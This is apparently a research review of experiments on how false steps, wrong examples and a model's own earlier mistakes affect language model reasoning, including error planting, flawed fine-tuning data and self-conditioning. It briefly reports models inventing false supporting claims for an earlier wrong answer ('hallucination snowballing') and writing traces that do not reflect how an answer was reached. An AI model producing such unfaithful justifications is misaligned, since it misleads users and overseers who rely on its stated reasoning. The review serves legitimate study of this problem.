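Both sides planted errors of that kind. The "first step" in Liao and colleagues' experiment is a complete solution. Their published example ends by adding 100 and 13 to get 113, and the altered version gives 103 but leaves every earlier line correct. They placed the text at the beginning of the thinking, but the error is in the last line of the solution, as in Garcia's tests with a wrong stated answer.

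The last step of a GSM8K solution also normally calculates the answer. Zhang and colleagues illustrate a late error with a baker who has 90 cookies left and bakes 30 more. The altered step says that this makes 115, which is the answer to the problem. Their operator errors point the same way: an error in step 2 cost 44 points when step 2 was the last step and 18 when another step followed. (The problems differed, so this isn't a clean comparison.)

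The studies therefore agree more than their titles suggest. Models often adopt a wrong number if it appears as the result of a worked solution, whether at the start or the end of the thinking. Liao and colleagues' distilled model wrote about 1,100 more tokens after the false result and still usually got the problem wrong, so a false result can affect the final answer without coming immediately before it. A bare header above the question has much less effect, perhaps because no reasoning leads up to it.

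A few effects of position remain. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on four-step chains, the drop doubled when the error moved from step 2 to step 3, though neither step states the answer. The rise is plausible because the model has fewer steps left to repair a later error, but the flat figures in the appendix make it hard to rely on. In von Recum and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, earlier changes hurt more. This may be because a long chain often contains the right answer well before it ends.

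Garcia planted errors in the solutions to 60 artificial problems. The solutions never include the answer. Their first steps copy quantities from the question and name them, and the later steps use those names. Errors in the first third of a solution cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, from 80% to 3%. Errors in the middle or last third left accuracy at 70% or more.

Garcia counts this as further evidence that sensitivity follows the stated answer. I don't think it is, because the first third of these solutions contains the starting quantities and not the answer. The result better fits the more ordinary explanation that an error does the most harm when the answer depends on the false value and the right value appears nowhere else in the solution. This would also explain the table above, where the answer line supplies the right value after an early error and the wrong one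 after a late error.

On this evidence, there is no good reason for a monitor to give early or late steps more weight just because of their position. Zhang and colleagues built a checking method that gives late steps extra weight. With it, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K was 86.9%, compared with 84.3% when all steps had equal weight. But that gain could come entirely from checking the step that calculates the answer.

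### When planting an error changes the process

*Schrödinger's CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026) raises the deeper problem that planting an error can change the process researchers want to measure. The Brown University team studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, as it added three-digit numbers. The model splits the second number into hundreds, tens and ones, then adds each in turn. For 111 + 435, it writes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546.

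The researchers changed a digit in one step, for instance turning 511 into 611, and looked at the next number the model wrote. On average, that number followed from the false digit (here 641) 39% of the time. Even when the changed number was the final sum, which only had to be copied, the model copied the false sum about half the time and otherwise gave the original one.

Researchers let the model continue freely after a planted error and labelled 60 continuations by hand. The model openly corrected the error in 73% of them, and the error propagated in 3%. In 23%, the model reached the right answer without mentioning the error. In one of these, the planted error changed 252 + 100 to 252 + 500, and the model subtracted 325 to get back to the right sum.

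One possible explanation is that the model hardly uses its written steps. Kang and colleagues tested another, that the model normally uses a step but stops relying on it when something about it looks wrong. A model's attention pattern determines how much it draws on each earlier token as it computes the next one. Kang and colleagues recorded attention patterns from additions without errors, then forced the model to use these patterns while it processed a false digit.

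When its attention patterns were forced, the model followed the false digit in the second addition of the chain 73% of the time, compared with 21% when its attention could change freely. Forcing alone did not cause the increase, because the model followed the false digit only 15% of the time when the forced patterns came from other additions with planted errors. The model apparently shifts its attention away from a digit that doesn't fit.

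If models often do this, a high rate of silent bypass, like Gemma's on GSM8K, doesn't show that a model ignores its steps in normal use, and planting errors underestimates how much the written reasoning matters.

Garcia has some evidence that GSM8K chains do matter to small models. When Garcia stopped Qwen2.5-3B partway through its own chain and asked for the answer, it was right 2% of the time after the first step and 27% after three steps, compared with 56% after the full chain. The model evidently did not have the answer at the start, although stopping it early also prevents any further computation.

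Kang and colleagues' evidence is narrow. It comes mainly from one step of a very simple task, in chains they rewrote into a standard format. The pattern was weaker at most of the other steps where it appeared. On harder tasks, a model may not detect a false step in time to shift its attention.

### Planted errors and a model's own errors

Phan and colleagues' models recovered from their own mistakes far less often than from planted ones, but their own mistakes were also on harder problems. A fair test would compare the same problem with and without one of the model's own mistakes.

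Liao and colleagues came close to this with a benchmark called LaBoR. They had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B write the beginnings of solutions to competition problems, and kept only those from which both this model and a larger one failed to reach the right answer. Further filtering left 53 problems, each with one bad beginning. They gave these beginnings to eight open reasoning models as if the models had written them. Seven of the models scored between 3.7 and 11.4 points lower than they did when given the question alone. The accuracy of the largest model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, did not fall.

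These drops are far smaller than the 66-point drop from a false result, but the figures aren't comparable. Even the best model solved only 47% of the LaBoR problems, so accuracy had less room to fall. The smallest drop is about two problems out of 53.

The beginnings may also contain few real errors, because Liao and colleagues selected them for leading to wrong answers and did not check whether their statements were false. In one published example, about a two-by-two grid of squares, the annotation lists two mistakes. One is the assumption, which is correct, that each square shares two sides with its neighbors and has two outer sides. The other is that the model's approach is needlessly abstract. LaBoR seems to measure recovery from an unpromising start as much as recovery from a false statement.

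Forced continuation can also differ from normal use in where the earlier text appears. Companies with closed models generally don't let outsiders write inside a model's private thinking, so Liao and colleagues pasted the bad beginnings into the prompt when they tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results did not follow the pattern of the open models. Cui and colleagues' test has the same limitation. A model may treat text in a prompt as a claim from the user, and may be more or less willing to challenge that than its own reasoning.

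Some real systems resemble these experiments, such as an agent that rereads its notes. Garcia also tested Qwen2.5-3B on solutions the model had written itself, with the stated answer changed. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, about as often as with solutions from the test set.

The effect of the answer line nearly disappeared in Garcia's largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, so the figures for small models may not apply to frontier systems. Frontier systems may still be vulnerable, however, because the 32-billion-parameter model resisted wrong answers to grade-school problems, and nobody has shown that a much larger model would do the same near the limit of its ability.

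### Measuring a chain without altering it

Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, avoid planting altogether. Their team at Apple takes a chain that a model wrote, cuts it off at some point and has the same model finish it many times. The share of right answers estimates what they call the potential of the chain up to that point:

potential(c, x) = P(right answer | question x, partial chain c).

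The potential at each point is the share of 128 continuations that reach the right answer. If 32 of them are right just before a step and 96 just after it, the step has raised the potential from 25% to 75%. Every continuation starts from text the model wrote itself, so there is no inserted step for it to detect.

They applied this to six models on AIME problems from 2024, using only chains that ended in the right answer. Depending on the model, 36% to 62% of these chains contained a sharp rise, often at the step that introduced the key idea, and 5% to 41% contained a sharp drop. The potential rose steadily in only 15% to 45% of chains. A chain can therefore reach the right answer even if it includes a passage that would have made most other attempts fail.

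Such a passage need not contain an error. In one problem about a box, Qwen2.5-7B used a standard inequality that is true but too weak to give the answer. The potential fell sharply, then recovered when the model wrote that two unknowns had to be equal. Steps that look trivial can also matter a great deal. The last big rise in potential in the same chain came from simple arithmetic that the model usually got wrong.

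Some chains had almost no potential until the very end. Bachmann and colleagues attribute most of these to lucky guesses, which a check of the final answer alone would pass. In one, Qwen3-0.6B answered "80" and wrote that its reasoning did not support this. Potential rose this late in 20% of the correct chains from the smallest Qwen2.5 model and in none from Qwen3-32B.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the average potential of correct chains can never fall from one token to the next, but selecting only correct chains is enough to produce this result. Suppose a step leads half of all chains to a potential of 80% and the other half to 20%. The average over all chains is still 50%, as it was before the step, so the model's overall success rate has not changed. But four-fifths of the correct answers come from the better half, so the average among chains that end correctly rises to 0.8 × 80%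 + 0.2 × 20% = 68%.

The potential is also a poor measure of the importance of steps that a model performs reliably. A long multiplication may be essential to the answer and leave the potential unchanged, because the model would do it correctly in nearly every continuation. Similarly, a false statement that the model nearly always corrects later would barely lower the potential. Bachmann and colleagues did not label steps as true or false, so their sharp drops come from both real mistakes and sound ideas that did not lead to the answer. With such labels, the same method could measure how much a model's own errors reduce its chance of a right answer.

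## Experiments that teach or prompt models with wrong reasoning

Errors can also occur in the examples that a model learns from. Suppose a prompt contains a worked solution about library books, with a false subtraction in it, and then asks the bakery question. The prompt gives no false number of rolls, so the model has no wrong value to copy into its own chain about the bakery. If an error is planted in the model's own chain instead, the model has to correct or ignore a false value in its current calculation to answer correctly. Experiments with wrong examples test what a model picks up from examples, so they don't show that a model's own errors do no harm, although people often quote them as if they did.

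### Wrong worked examples in a prompt

In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) gave InstructGPT several worked examples before each question, all rewritten so that the reasoning no longer led logically to the answer. One example asks how many chocolates remain if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35. The invalid solution says the sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39.

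On GSM8K, the model got 48.5% of problems right when prompted with examples of valid reasoning, 39.5% with examples of invalid reasoning, and 15.4% with examples that gave only answers. Wang and colleagues say that the invalid examples keep over 80% of the performance achieved with valid ones. As a share of the gain over answer-only examples, the figure is 73%. By their counts, only one of the two reasoning prompts led to the right answer on 196 problems, the valid one on 134 and the invalid one on 62. Chance would almost never produce such a split, which suggests that the two kinds of example differ systematically, though Wang and colleagues doubt that they do.

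When the model reached a right answer after seeing invalid examples, its own reasoning was nearly always sound. The result therefore provides very little evidence about how errors in the model's own reasoning affect its answer.

Other changes to the examples lowered accuracy much more. It fell to 23.1% when Wang and colleagues put the contents of the steps in random order, and to 11.0%, below the answer-only score, when they replaced the numbers and wording with ones unrelated to the question.

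*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) also found that logically invalid examples worked nearly as well as valid ones on BIG-Bench Hard, and better than examples with only answers. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) reused the invalid GSM8K examples with newer models and found that valid examples no longer had a clear advantage. ChatGPT scored 79.2% with invalid examples and 77.3% with valid ones, while GPT-4 scored 89.5% and 89.8%. The paper concludes that the examples mainly showed these models what format to use.

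But *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by 1.4% to 19.8% when the examples in its prompt contained irrelevant thoughts, and by 2.2% to 40.4% when they contained inaccurate ones.

An experiment in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models* (2022) helps explain why results differ so much. Each example had a question, reasoning and an answer, and the researchers shuffled one of these three parts among the examples.

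| Part shuffled | Parts that still match | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | All three | 91.7% |
| Questions | Reasoning and answer | 73.8% |
| Reasoning | Question and answer | 43.8% |
| Answers | Question and reasoning | 17.0% |

The match between each example's reasoning and its answer mattered most. A model apparently learns from the examples to give the answer that its own reasoning reaches. The invalid chocolate solution still teaches this, because its reasoning reaches 39 and its answer is 39. An example whose reasoning reaches 39 but whose answer is 12 teaches the model to ignore its own reasoning.

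Another likely factor is whether the model already knows the method. GPT-4 doesn't need a prompt to teach it grade-school arithmetic. For addition in base 9, the examples might have to teach the rule, and a false step in them could teach the wrong rule. This is only a conjecture, but it would fit the wide range of GPT-3.5's losses.

*From Harm to Help* (2025) reports that even correct examples can mislead reasoning models, which copy steps and conclusions from examples that merely look similar to the question. In its published case, a model was given a problem about divisibility by 22 and an example about splitting the digits 1 to 8 into two numbers. The model copied from the example and assumed, without deriving it, that the digits in odd and even positions each add up to 18. This is true if the number uses each of the digits 1 to 8 once, because the digits total 36 and divisibility by 11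 then forces the two sums to be equal.

### Training on chains that end in a wrong answer

Examples in a prompt affect only one response. In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train a model to reproduce example solutions token by token, which changes the model itself.

In *Shape of Thought* (2025), Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write 64 solutions to each training problem and sorted them by whether the final answer was right. They then fine-tuned smaller models on either the solutions with right answers or those with wrong answers. The tests included Countdown, a puzzle where the model must reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a few given numbers.

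| Test and model | Human-written solutions | Model-written, right answers | Model-written, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Gemma-2-2B | 29% | 38% | 40% |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 58% | 59% |
| MATH500, Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 23% | 19% |
| Countdown, Gemma-2-2B | (none exist) | 36% | 16% |

In the first three rows, models trained on solutions with wrong answers scored higher than models trained on correct solutions written by people. However, the human-written solutions were a weak baseline. Without fine-tuning, the same models scored 25%, 39% and 17% on these tests when the prompt included four examples, so training on the human solutions had hardly helped. Chandra and colleagues also report the best test score from each training run, which inflates all the figures.

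Part of the advantage of model-written text comes from its style. When Gemma-2-27B reworded the human solutions without changing their content, a 9-billion-parameter model's MATH500 score rose from 30% to 37%. Chandra and colleagues argue that a model learns more easily from text that resembles what it would write itself.

Their other explanation is that most steps in a "wrong" chain are right. They read ten chains with wrong answers and found only minor problems in six. One of the chains counts the ways of choosing four courses. It sets up the three cases correctly, but counts 6 pairs instead of 3 in two of them, so it gets 15 instead of 9. They also read ten chains with right answers and judged four of them wrong. One of these four counts the same case three times and reaches 9 by luck.

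To test this explanation, the researchers had Gemma-2-27B write solutions that were flawed throughout, with invented formulas, and mixed them with its solutions that reached the right answer. As the share of flawed solutions rose from zero to 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%, the MATH500 score of Gemma-2-2B fine-tuned on the mix fell from 23% to 18%, 14%, 12% and 8%. The last score is below the 12% that Gemma-2-2B got without fine-tuning or examples. Style can't explain the decline, because the same model wrote both kinds of solution and both were about equally predictable to Gemma-2-2B at the start of training.

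In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains of reasoning written by the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, and altered the chains in several ways. They averaged the scores over four mathematics tests.

| Training chains | Average score |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 54.2% |
| Correct chains | 66.3% |
| Chains with wrong answers | 63.1% |
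| 70% of digits made random | 62.0% |
| All digits made random | 2.7% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5% |

(The paper prints 56.7% for the model without fine-tuning, but the four scores it lists average 54.2%.)

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters and the content of individual steps hardly does. The shuffled chains support the claim about structure, since they contain the same steps as the correct ones but lose most of the benefit. The evidence that content hardly matters is weaker than it looks, because a model can still learn the right digits when most digits are random. With 70% of digits made random, the right one still appears 37% of the time (the 30% left alone, plus a tenth of the other 70%), and each wrong digit appears 7% of the time. If the context makes the right digit clear, a model that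 learns these frequencies still gives the right digit the highest probability. When all digits are random, each is equally likely, so the model can learn nothing from them, and its score falls to 2.7%.

The chains with replaced steps also still ended with the original, correct write-up of the solution. Like the shuffled answers above, they may have taught the model that its final response does not depend on its thinking.

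### Traces that belong to another problem

The most extreme version of these experiments uses reasoning that has nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving the path, the model wrote a log of each cell explored by A*, a standard search algorithm. A program could check every entry. For a second training set, the researchers swapped the logs between mazes but kept the correct path for each maze. They later ran the same comparison on Qwen3-8B, which already had general training.

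| Training examples | Small model, familiar mazes | Small model, new type | Qwen3-8B, familiar mazes | Qwen3-8B, new type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Correct log, then path | 79.9% | 54.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Swapped log, then path | 83.3% | 52.6% | 98.0% | 76.6% |

The small model did about as well with irrelevant logs as with correct ones, and far better than with no log. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the benefit of such text does not come from its meaning, and they consider the results for Qwen3-8B largely consistent with this. But those results seem to contradict it, since Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with irrelevant logs than with none, while correct logs added 21 points on the new type of maze.

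An irrelevant log could help by giving the model more tokens over which to compute. A language model processes each token in a fixed number of stages, and later tokens can draw on the internal results of earlier ones even if the text is meaningless. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by Pfau, Merrill and Bowman in which models wrote repeated filler tokens instead of a chain of thought. When the task was to find three numbers in a list that add up to a target, filler worked almost as well as a written chain whose steps could run in parallel. In this task, a model can check many triples at once. Filler did not seem to replace a chain in which each step needs the result of the one before.

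Alternatively, the logs may have helped during training. Even a log from the wrong maze shows which cells are neighbours and how a search spreads, both of which a model trained from scratch has to learn. Replacing the log with filler at test time would help distinguish the two explanations.

### A control with no trace at all

Puduppully and colleagues, who include some of the maze researchers, moved the experiment to arithmetic word problems. They trained models with 124 million parameters on the synthetic problems from *Physics of Language Models*, which a program can check step by step. They also trained a model to answer with no trace. This table shows accuracy on problems that need 5, 10 or 15 operations:

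| Training traces | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100% | 100% | 98.8% |
| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 100% | 95.4% | 74.9% |
| None | 98.2% | 58.2% | 24.7% |
| Swapped between problems | 96.5% | 36.6% | 19.9% |

Averaged over the range of problems seen in training, the model with swapped traces was right 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the model with no trace. The 82% alone overstates how well irrelevant reasoning worked, because most of the problems were short. On the longest ones, the model with swapped traces did only slightly better than the 15% that a program would get by always answering zero.

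This control best distinguishes the explanations. Swapped traces have the right format and provide plenty of extra tokens, but they did not beat having no trace. Neither feature is therefore enough, which leaves the content of the trace as the main source of the benefit on long calculations. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that mazes differ because the new maze types change the layout of a fixed grid, whereas adding operations to a word problem makes the model do more steps in sequence. This explanation is plausible, but the maze results do not test it. Valmeekam and colleagues tried mazes that need longer searches, and accuracy fell from 68% within the training range to 16% on the longest. But they report this only for a model trained on correct logs, so it does not show whether a model trained on swapped logs would have done worse.

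### When reinforcement learning follows the wrong examples

Developers often fine-tune a reasoning model on examples and then apply reinforcement learning. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, asked whether reinforcement learning repairs damage from the fine-tuning. They put realistic errors into GSM8K solutions in 360 ways, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on each resulting set, then rewarded it for right answers to the original problems. A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right.

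After fine-tuning, average accuracy was 43.6% with clean solutions and 13.8% when every solution was corrupt. The most harmful combination was correct steps followed by a wrong answer, where the reasoning and answer again do not match. After reinforcement learning, accuracy was about 60% regardless of how many solutions had been corrupt.

Misra and colleagues also tried eight tiny examples, each with one false sum, such as 655 + 115 = 26. Reinforcement learning then brought the model to 69.3%, compared with 60.7% after fine-tuning on the full set of correct solutions and 35.0% with no fine-tuning. The eight examples could only have taught the format, which mattered a great deal because the scoring program accepted only answers marked in exactly the right way. With 32 attempts per problem, the model without fine-tuning solved 80%, and other starting points added less than 10 points. Eight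 tiny examples with correct sums led to only 60.9%, so the advantage of the false ones is probably luck.

The recovery also depended on known correct answers. The experiment does not show what happens when a grader cannot check the answer, and it covers one small model on easy problems.

### Reading a trace as an explanation

A trace can be useful to a model without being readable. *State over Tokens* (2025) proposes treating reasoning tokens as a store for intermediate results, which the model need not use according to their English meaning. The scrambled traces above fit this description. The model wrote a jumble of names and numbers, followed by normal sentences, and still did far better than with no trace. Although a person could not follow the jumble, it contained the same names and values as the original sentences.

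Correct training examples do not guarantee valid traces either. Puduppully and colleagues tested the model they had trained on correct traces on problems with 23 operations, well beyond the 15 it had seen in training. Of its right answers, 31.6% came with an invalid trace, compared with 0.5% at 15 operations. Many of these flaws were harmless, however. Of the 750 invalid traces, 352 were malformed, 234 used the wrong quantity but got the right value anyway, and in 119 the model later multiplied a wrong value by zero. (All the arithmetic is modulo 23, so every value is between 0 and 22 and coincidences are common.)

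In the same data, the answer was right 94% of the time when the trace was valid and 32% of the time when it was invalid. A reader could therefore have learned a lot about whether to trust an answer by checking its trace, but could not have assumed from a right answer that the trace was valid.

Reinforcement learning can weaken the link between a valid log and a right answer, because it usually rewards only the answer. In one of Valmeekam and colleagues' maze models, it raised accuracy from 56% to 89% but lowered the share of right answers with a valid log from 81% to 43%. In another of their models, that share stayed near 98%.

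*Position* (2025), which urges people to stop treating these tokens as thoughts, is right that a fluent trace is weak evidence about how a model reached its answer. A model can learn to write convincing steps from its training examples whether or not it uses those steps to reach its answer. That doesn't mean that models in general ignore what they write, or that a false step is harmless. In every example used to train the swapped-trace models, the trace was irrelevant to the answer. In sound solutions, the earlier steps lead to the answer, so a model trained on them may well rely on its own earlier steps, including false ones.

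## Experiments with a model's own earlier wrong answers

In ordinary use, a model also rereads its own wrong answers, from the start of the same reply or from several turns earlier in a conversation. Researchers have tested whether the model repeats these answers and whether they lead it to make new mistakes.

### Answering first and explaining afterwards

Early chat models usually answered a yes-or-no question with "Yes" or "No" before giving their reasons. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote 1,500 such questions that a model can rarely work out before its first word, so that word was often a guess. A third asked whether a number was prime, a third whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college, and a third whether a list of flights connected two cities. ChatGPT got 40% of the questions right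 and GPT-4 got 17%.

The models supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, said that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is actually 9685. The researchers extracted such claims and asked the same model about them in a new session, for instance whether 13 is a factor of 9677. ChatGPT recognised 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 recognised 87%. Zhang and colleagues use the term *hallucination snowballing* for cases where a model invents a claim to fit its earlier mistake, although it can recognise the claim as false when asked about it separately. In the published examples, the correct answer to every follow-up question was "no", so a model biased towards "no" would have appeared to know more than it did.

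Asking the models to think step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and cut the error rate to at most 10% on primes and 30% on flights. But 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, so an early error could still lead to others.

### A running total with a falsified history

Sinha and colleagues studied how a model's earlier mistakes affect its later answers, using a task so easy that lack of knowledge could hardly explain a new mistake. The model receives a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a value between −99 and 99. In each turn it receives one word, and it must add that word's value to a running total and report only the new total. If the first two words are "alarm", worth 88, and "coach", worth −31, the correct totals are 88 and 57.

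Most models were almost always right on the first turn, but their accuracy fell as the task went on. The formula for the longest task a model can complete assumes instead that the error rate is constant. Either the growing length of the context or the mistakes in it could have caused the decline.

To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier mistakes, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier replies so that a chosen share of the totals was false, then measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier totals are correct, any fall in accuracy since turn 1 must come from length. Since the number of turns is the same in every case, any further fall at turn 100 as the share of false totals rises must come from the mistakes.

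The experiment scored each update against the previous total, whether or not that total was correct, so a model could score 100% even if every total it reported was wrong. The score therefore measures induced errors but not inherited ones.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of false totals in the history rose, an effect that Sinha and colleagues call *self-conditioning*. Larger models stayed accurate over more turns. Those with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they too got worse as the errors increased. This may be because a history full of false totals works like a set of examples, and larger models are better at picking up the pattern in examples.

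Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were not affected, even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to succeed at the task rather than to produce the likeliest continuation. Or they may be protected because the software deletes the thinking from earlier turns, so that the model considers each new turn more independently.

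Their other tests don't settle which explanation is right. Gemma 3 models still showed self-conditioning when they wrote out a chain of thought, but unlike the Qwen3 models, they lacked the same training and their old chains stayed in the history. The old chains had to stay because the models stopped writing new ones without them.

Sinha and colleagues also report that the Qwen3 models' thinking did not refer back to earlier answers, which is puzzling for a running total. A model that ignored the previous total would have to add up all the words again, and under the stated scoring rule its true total would count as wrong whenever the previous total was false. The stable scores make more sense if the models took the latest total as given and added the new value correctly.

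Gemma 3 12B kept its accuracy for longer when it could see only the most recent part of the history, and the shorter that part was, the better it did. Removing old turns shortened the context as well as removing errors, so the test can't show how much each contributed. The method also works only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Telling the models to recheck their total every turn was less successful. It helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the context window, and the thinking Qwen3 models sometimes made new mistakes while rechecking.

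The evidence is weaker outside this artificial task. Sinha and colleagues read annotated logs of failed agents and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. An agent may keep repeating a mistake because it is copying its own history or because it never knew how to do the task.

### One false count, carried forward

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, studied inherited errors in the same kind of task. The experiment gave Qwen3-8B, with thinking off, up to 400 short records one at a time. The model had to begin each reply with the number of records processed so far, then do a simple task on the new record, such as adding two numbers. Without intervention, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps.

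Serval then added 10 to the count in one of the model's replies, soon after step 100, and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. Each number was one more than the last, so by Sinha and colleagues' rule the model was updating the count perfectly. The false value caused no further counting errors in the steps Serval checked, but a single error in a history of correct counts is a much milder test than a history full of errors.

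In a second set of 20 runs, a line before each new record stated the last correct count. The model returned to the true count within two steps in every run. A model can evidently abandon its own wrong value if the text also contains the right one.

The count was also easy to disrupt without a planted error. When irrelevant text came before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, although its addition was barely affected. A list of the codes it had already seen, meant to help with another part of the task, had the same effect on the count.

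Serval tested whether the reminder could prevent this damage over 200 steps. With irrelevant text alone, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. When the correct count was added before each record, it never lost count, but with neutral text of the same length it lost count in 19 runs. A single reminder after the first mistake was much less reliable. Of 15 runs, 5 never recovered and only 4 stayed correct until the end. The reminders came from a program that always had the true count. An agent's own notes might be less reliable, and a false count saved in them could cause errors instead of preventing them.

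### Wrong answers to the same question

In *Pigeonholing* (2026), Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues showed models a wrong answer to a question, then asked them the question again. In one version, the model appeared to have given the wrong answer in earlier turns, and the user had not objected. In the other, the user suggested the wrong answer. In the mathematics and coding tests, the wrong answer was usually the model's most common mistake on that question, and in the multiple-choice tests it was a wrong option picked at random.

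The mathematics test had 43 problems about shapes:

| Model | No wrong answer shown | Wrong answer in two earlier turns | Wrong answer suggested by user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | 16.6% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.9% | 38.1% | 41.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.6% | 79.3% | 68.6% |

Nam and colleagues summarise this as a 38% drop, relative to each model's starting accuracy and averaged over all three models and both versions. But the models differed widely. GPT-4.1 lost about 62% of its right answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost about 13%.

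In coding, the average drop was 40%. For each model, Nam and colleagues chose 50 problems it had failed on its first try, so the drop could be much smaller on problems the model normally solves. The models also faced different problems, so their scores can't be compared with each other.

Accuracy fell further when the wrong answer was repeated more times. On six multiple-choice tests, three small open models lost 10% to 42% of their accuracy after one earlier wrong answer and 24% to 62% after five. Most of the new wrong answers were copies of the earlier one. When seven open models answered difficult science questions after ten repetitions, 75% to 99% of their wrong answers were the one they had been shown, compared with about 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options.

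The models also copied earlier answers that were correct. Nam and colleagues showed them correct but unusual programs, such as one that looked up the answer in a list of every possible input. After seeing such a program in five earlier turns, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used the same approach in all 50 attempts on three of five problems.

The earlier turns in the mathematics test contained only an answer, with no working, which may also have done harm. Gemma 3 stopped writing chains of thought when its earlier turns had none, and GPT-4.1 might likewise have answered without working the problem out. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because a user's suggestion harmed GPT-4.1's performance almost as much, and that version of the test had no earlier replies to imitate.

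### Why thinking helped in one task and not in the other

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a thinking model, lost more than a third of its right answers in Nam and colleagues' mathematics test, but the Qwen3 models, with thinking on, lost nothing in the running-total task. These results conflict partly because the two tests are scored differently. Carrying a wrong value forward counts as correct in the running-total task, while repeating a wrong answer counts as a failure in the mathematics test.

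The tasks also differ in which question the wrong text answers. In the running-total task, the earlier totals answer earlier questions, so even if they are wrong, the model can look up the new word and do the addition afresh. In Nam and colleagues' task, the wrong answer is to the same question the model has to solve, so the model can copy it instead of working out a new one.

If this difference matters, the same Qwen3 models should become vulnerable when they see a wrong answer to the current question. Cheng and colleagues ran nearly that test. They gave reasoning models one or two wrong solutions, written by several open models, and told them to check each solution before writing a new one. They used only problems that the open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. This table shows some of the results on competition mathematics (AIME and HMMT), graduate-level science questions (GPQA),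 and the Game of 24, in which the player must combine four numbers to make 24:

| Model and test | No wrong solution | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 65% | 41% | 30% |
| Qwen3-32B, GPQA | 58% | 34% | 23% |
| Qwen3-32B, Game of 24 | 78% | 43% | 25% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, AIME 2024 | 52% | 18% | 21% |
| GPT-5, AIME 2025 | 88% | 82% | 83% |
| GPT-5, HMMT 2024 | 77% | 78% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, AIME 2025 | 94% | 90% | 92% |

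Thinking did not protect Qwen3-32B here, which supports the idea that seeing an answer to the same question causes the damage. But these problems are also much harder than adding a two-digit number, so we can't tell from the table whether the damage comes instead from the difficulty of checking that answer.

Nam and colleagues' multiple-choice results suggest that the effect of earlier wrong answers also depends on the question's difficulty. After five wrong answers to the same question, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 97% to 95% on ARC, a set of school science questions, but from 41% to 15% on GPQA. So wrong answers can be almost harmless when the model can easily find the right one. The effect also depends on the model, since Gemma-2-2B's accuracy on ARC fell from 86% to 50%.

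Nam and colleagues argue that a model's initial accuracy on a problem is not strongly related to its accuracy after seeing an error. With earlier wrong turns, the correlation was 0.13 for GPT-4.1, which fits this claim, but 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which do not.

The limit on thinking may also explain some of the conflict. Nam and colleagues limited Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2,048 tokens of thinking, and it lost 27 points after the earlier wrong turns. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, the same model never lost more than 8 points on any of the four mathematics sets. But its scores on most of those sets were nearly perfect without a wrong solution, so the problems may have been easy for it.

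Researchers could test this more directly with the running-total task by showing the model a wrong total for the current turn, asking for that total again, and checking whether thinking still helps. The arithmetic would be as easy as before, and only the turn that the wrong total belongs to would change.

### Knowing that the earlier answer is wrong

A wrong earlier answer can lower a model's accuracy even when the model is told that the answer is wrong. Cheng and colleagues labelled the solution as incorrect in the prompt and warned the model not to copy it. On most tests, accuracy still fell well below the level without a wrong solution.

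They also looked separately at cases in which the model itself had judged the solution to be wrong. In these cases, the Nemotron models did about as well as they did with no solution, or better. GPT-OSS-20B got 28.5% of the AIME 2024 problems right, compared with 52% when it started fresh. The comparison isn't exact, because the model reached the correct verdict more often on some problems than on others.

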